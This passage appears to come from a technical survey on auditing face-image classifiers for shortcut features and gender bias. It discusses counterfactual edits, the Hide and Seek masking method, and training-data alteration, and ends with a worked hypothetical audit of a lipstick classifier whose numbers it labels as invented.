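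Results on the 230 edited pairs also don't establish how a classifier treats men and women in real photographs. An ordinary classifier for blond hair gave different answers to the two pictures in 10.26% of the pairs. Jung and colleagues then trained a classifier to give the same answer to both pictures, and the figure fell to 2.53%. But on real photographs, the largest gap in predictions between men and women with the same true hair label grew from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points.

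They attribute this to features that correlate with sex but that the edit doesn't change, such as hair length. A classifier can pass the test by ignoring beards and jawlines but still treat long-haired people differently.

### Hiding parts of the picture

Covering a feature avoids the need to generate a new one. *Hide and Seek* automates this for features that a user describes in words:

1. A model that links images and text finds the 50 photographs that best match the description, such as "a person smiling".
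2. The same model finds the patches of each photograph that match best, usually about 7% of them.
3. The software hides these patches, choosing among seven ways of doing so, including blurring, black, noise and a change of hue.
4. It records how much the class probability drops, and averages the drop over the photographs.
5. It divides this average by the standard deviation of the drops.

The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so the classifier can be a black box. To check the resulting ranking of features, the researchers compared it with a reference ranking made using CelebAMask-HQ's hand-drawn outlines. For the reference, they blacked out each of 26 features in 100 photographs and measured the average change in the scores for Male and Attractive. The table gives the rank correlations with this reference for three kinds of network. The third method, PCBM, trains a simpler model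 to imitate the classifier and takes the importance of each concept from that model.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hide and Seek* | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 |
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 |
| PCBM, best of three versions | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 |

*Hide and Seek* clearly performs best, but its advantage may be inflated because the reference ranking also comes from hiding features. If a dark patch on a face lowers the score merely because it looks odd, both rankings will contain the same mistake. Karjauv's spider web example shows that this can happen, since the mask itself produced evidence for a spider. The researchers answer this objection with their coloured-block experiment, in which the average score of the ordinary concepts fell as the classifiers came to rely on the block. The scores changed as expected, but the experiment tests their overall size, not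 the order of the features.

The ResNet-18 correlation was 0.528 for gender classification and 0.702 for Attractive. This is good enough for choosing what to test next, but many of the 26 features must still be in the wrong order. The average for the two labels fell to 0.571 on photographs from LFW, another face collection, and to 0.463 on UTKFace, whose tight crops often cut off the neck and hairline.

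The last step of the method divides the average drop in probability by its standard deviation, so small, regular effects can rank above large ones that occur only in some photographs. A feature whose removal lowers the probability by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, scores 2, while one that lowers it by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, scores 0.8. A shortcut may well have a large effect in only some photographs, so an auditor should also look at the average drop before the division.

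Hiding the mouth removes the colour of the lips, their shape and the smile together, so it can't establish that a classifier uses lipstick. An auditor could establish this by deliberately changing the hue of the lips instead. Hiding parts of an image also can't remove something that has no location, such as lighting.

### Changing the training data

Another check is to alter the training data rather than the test pictures, and see whether a new classifier trained on it behaves differently. In *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens begin by mapping where the pictures contain information about an attribute. They train a network to guess an attribute of the whole face from a single 32 × 32 patch of a 128 × 128 picture. If it guesses confidently, the patch contains information about the attribute. Averaged over FairFace or CelebA, these maps show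 what a classifier *could* use, whereas the class summaries discussed so far are meant to show what a particular classifier does use.

They then trained gender classifiers on 3,000 men, none of whom had a chosen attribute, and 3,000 women, 2,000 of whom did. This gives a label correlation of −0.71. To discourage the classifiers from learning the attribute, they added noise to the regions that were most informative about it, or greyed them out. They tested every classifier on faces balanced by gender and by the attribute. The table shows the gap in accuracy between women and men, in percentage points, for the most successful alteration in each case:

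| Attribute | Biased data | Biased data, altered | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond Hair | 26 | 9 | 5 |
| Eyeglasses | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| Smiling | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Wearing Hat | 21 | 8 | 10 |

For blond hair, the gap shrank partly because accuracy for women fell by 12 points, while accuracy for men rose by 8. These changes imply a gap of about 6 points, not the 9 the paper reports. Overall accuracy dropped by 2 points, whereas balancing the data raised it by 6. The noise covered 30% of the picture, including hair that shows gender in ways other than its colour. Adding the same amount of noise elsewhere would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to the hair. The figures also come from the best of several settings, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

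The planted association mattered little for smiling, where the gap was 12 points with the bias and 13 without it. In a shorter training run, however, the gaps were 19 and 13 points, so the effect of the bias depended on how long the networks trained. De Coninck and colleagues point out that a gap remained even on balanced data, probably because the other 38 labels were still unbalanced.

### A worked audit: does the lipstick classifier use the eyes?

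Suppose an auditor suspects that a CelebA classifier detects lipstick partly from the eyes. Two findings give some reason for this suspicion. The lipstick heatmaps of Serianni and colleagues covered the eyes, and in the older network that Zhang, Wang and Zhu tested, hiding the mouth on two faces barely changed the lipstick score. The audit described here is hypothetical, and all its measurements are invented.

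The first step is to compare the class summary for one label with those for the others. In the averaged heatmaps for Wearing Lipstick, 35% of the attribution falls on the mouth and 25% on the eyes, which is about twice the 12% that the eyes get on average for the other labels. If the eyes had also got 12% for lipstick, that would be little evidence about this label, because some heatmap methods highlight conspicuous features whether or not the classifier uses them.

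**Then split the summary into four groups.** Using a method that keeps the sign, the auditor averages the attribution separately by lipstick and perceived gender:

| Group (invented values) | Eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Women with lipstick | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| Women without lipstick | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| Men with lipstick | −0.08 | +0.35 |
| Men without lipstick | −0.18 | −0.40 |

The mouth values vary with lipstick. They differ by 0.75 between people of the same gender with and without lipstick, and by only 0.10 between women and men with the same lipstick label. The eye values vary mostly with gender, differing by about 0.3 between women and men and by 0.1 or less between people with and without lipstick. The classifier may therefore be using the eyes as a sign of gender. If the eye values had varied with lipstick instead, it would be more likely that the classifier was using something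 that accompanies lipstick within each gender, such as mascara.

This is still only a pattern in an explanation. It also doesn't show whether the sign of gender is make-up or the shape of the eyes and brows.

The auditor takes photos of 200 women wearing both lipstick and eye make-up and recolours the lips, the area around the eyes, or both. Recolouring inside an outline is cruder than using a generator, but it doesn't change the hair or jewellery. As a control, the auditor recolours the forehead in a similar way. People who don't know the purpose of the audit check that the edits look natural.

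| Edit (invented values) | Median probability of lipstick | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Forehead recoloured | 0.93 | 2.59 |
| Eye make-up removed | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Lipstick removed | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Both removed | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The classifier relies on both the eye make-up and the lipstick, and more on the lipstick. Removing the eye make-up lowers the raw score, before it is turned into a probability, by about 1.5 whether or not there is lipstick. The probability falls by 0.16 with lipstick and by 0.32 without it because the probability scale compresses changes near 1, so this difference doesn't show that the classifier relies more on the eyes when the lips are bare.

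Other results would have led elsewhere:

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Only the lip edit lowers the score | The bright eyes in the summary were misleading, or the classifier uses some other property of the eyes |
| Removing eye make-up has no effect, but covering the eyes does | The classifier probably uses the shape of the eyes or brows |
| The forehead edit has as much effect as the eye edit | The classifier reacts to the editing itself |
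| Neither the lips nor the eyes matter | The evidence is elsewhere, perhaps in the hair or earrings |

**The auditor can test the rare groups.** The edits show reliance, but not how many mistakes it causes on real photographs. If the classifier uses eye make-up, it should often predict lipstick for women with made-up eyes and bare lips. CelebA has no label for eye make-up, so the auditor has people label it in photographs of 300 women without lipstick. They judge the lips from a crop that hides the eyes, because seeing eye make-up might lead them to assume lipstick too.

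The classifier wrongly reports lipstick on 54 of the 150 women with eye make-up (36%) and 18 of the 150 without it (12%). This difference is in the direction expected from the edits. Equal error rates would have meant that the classifier's reliance on eye make-up does little harm on photographs like these.

The other informative group is men with lipstick. CelebA's test set should contain roughly 60, and some of those labels will be wrong. Suppose 50 remain after checking and the classifier misses 20 of them (40%), compared with 6% of the women with lipstick. With so few faces, the true rate for men could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, but even 28% is far above 6%. Bare eyes may not be the whole reason, since men may wear paler lipstick. Adding eye make-up to the same 50 photographs would help to test this. If the classifier then detects lipstick on many of the faces it had missed,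 the bare eyes were part of the problem.

**Retrain on balanced data.** The last step asks where the reliance came from. The training set has only about 500 men with lipstick, so four equal groups by lipstick and gender give about 2,000 faces. A network trained on so few may behave differently for that reason alone, and the auditor therefore also trains on 2,000 random faces. A third set has eye make-up on half the faces in each of the four groups, with edited photographs where real ones run out. The auditor trains several networks on each set and repeats the edits. Raw scores can have different scales in different networks, so the last column divides the effect of the eye edit by that of the lip edit:

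| Training data (invented values) | Eye edit | Lip edit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 random faces | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 faces, balanced by lipstick and gender | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 faces, also balanced by eye make-up | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.08 |

Judging by the ratios for 2,000 faces, balancing by gender removes nearly half of the reliance on the eyes. Most of the rest disappears only when eye make-up is also uncorrelated with lipstick within each gender. Balancing the two labels that CelebA provides would therefore not have been enough, and the resampling test on blond hair raised the same possibility. If the ratio in the last row had stayed near 0.67, the correlation between eye make-up and lipstick could not have been the main cause, and the auditor would have had to check whether removing eye make-up had changed something else, such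 as the apparent age of the face.
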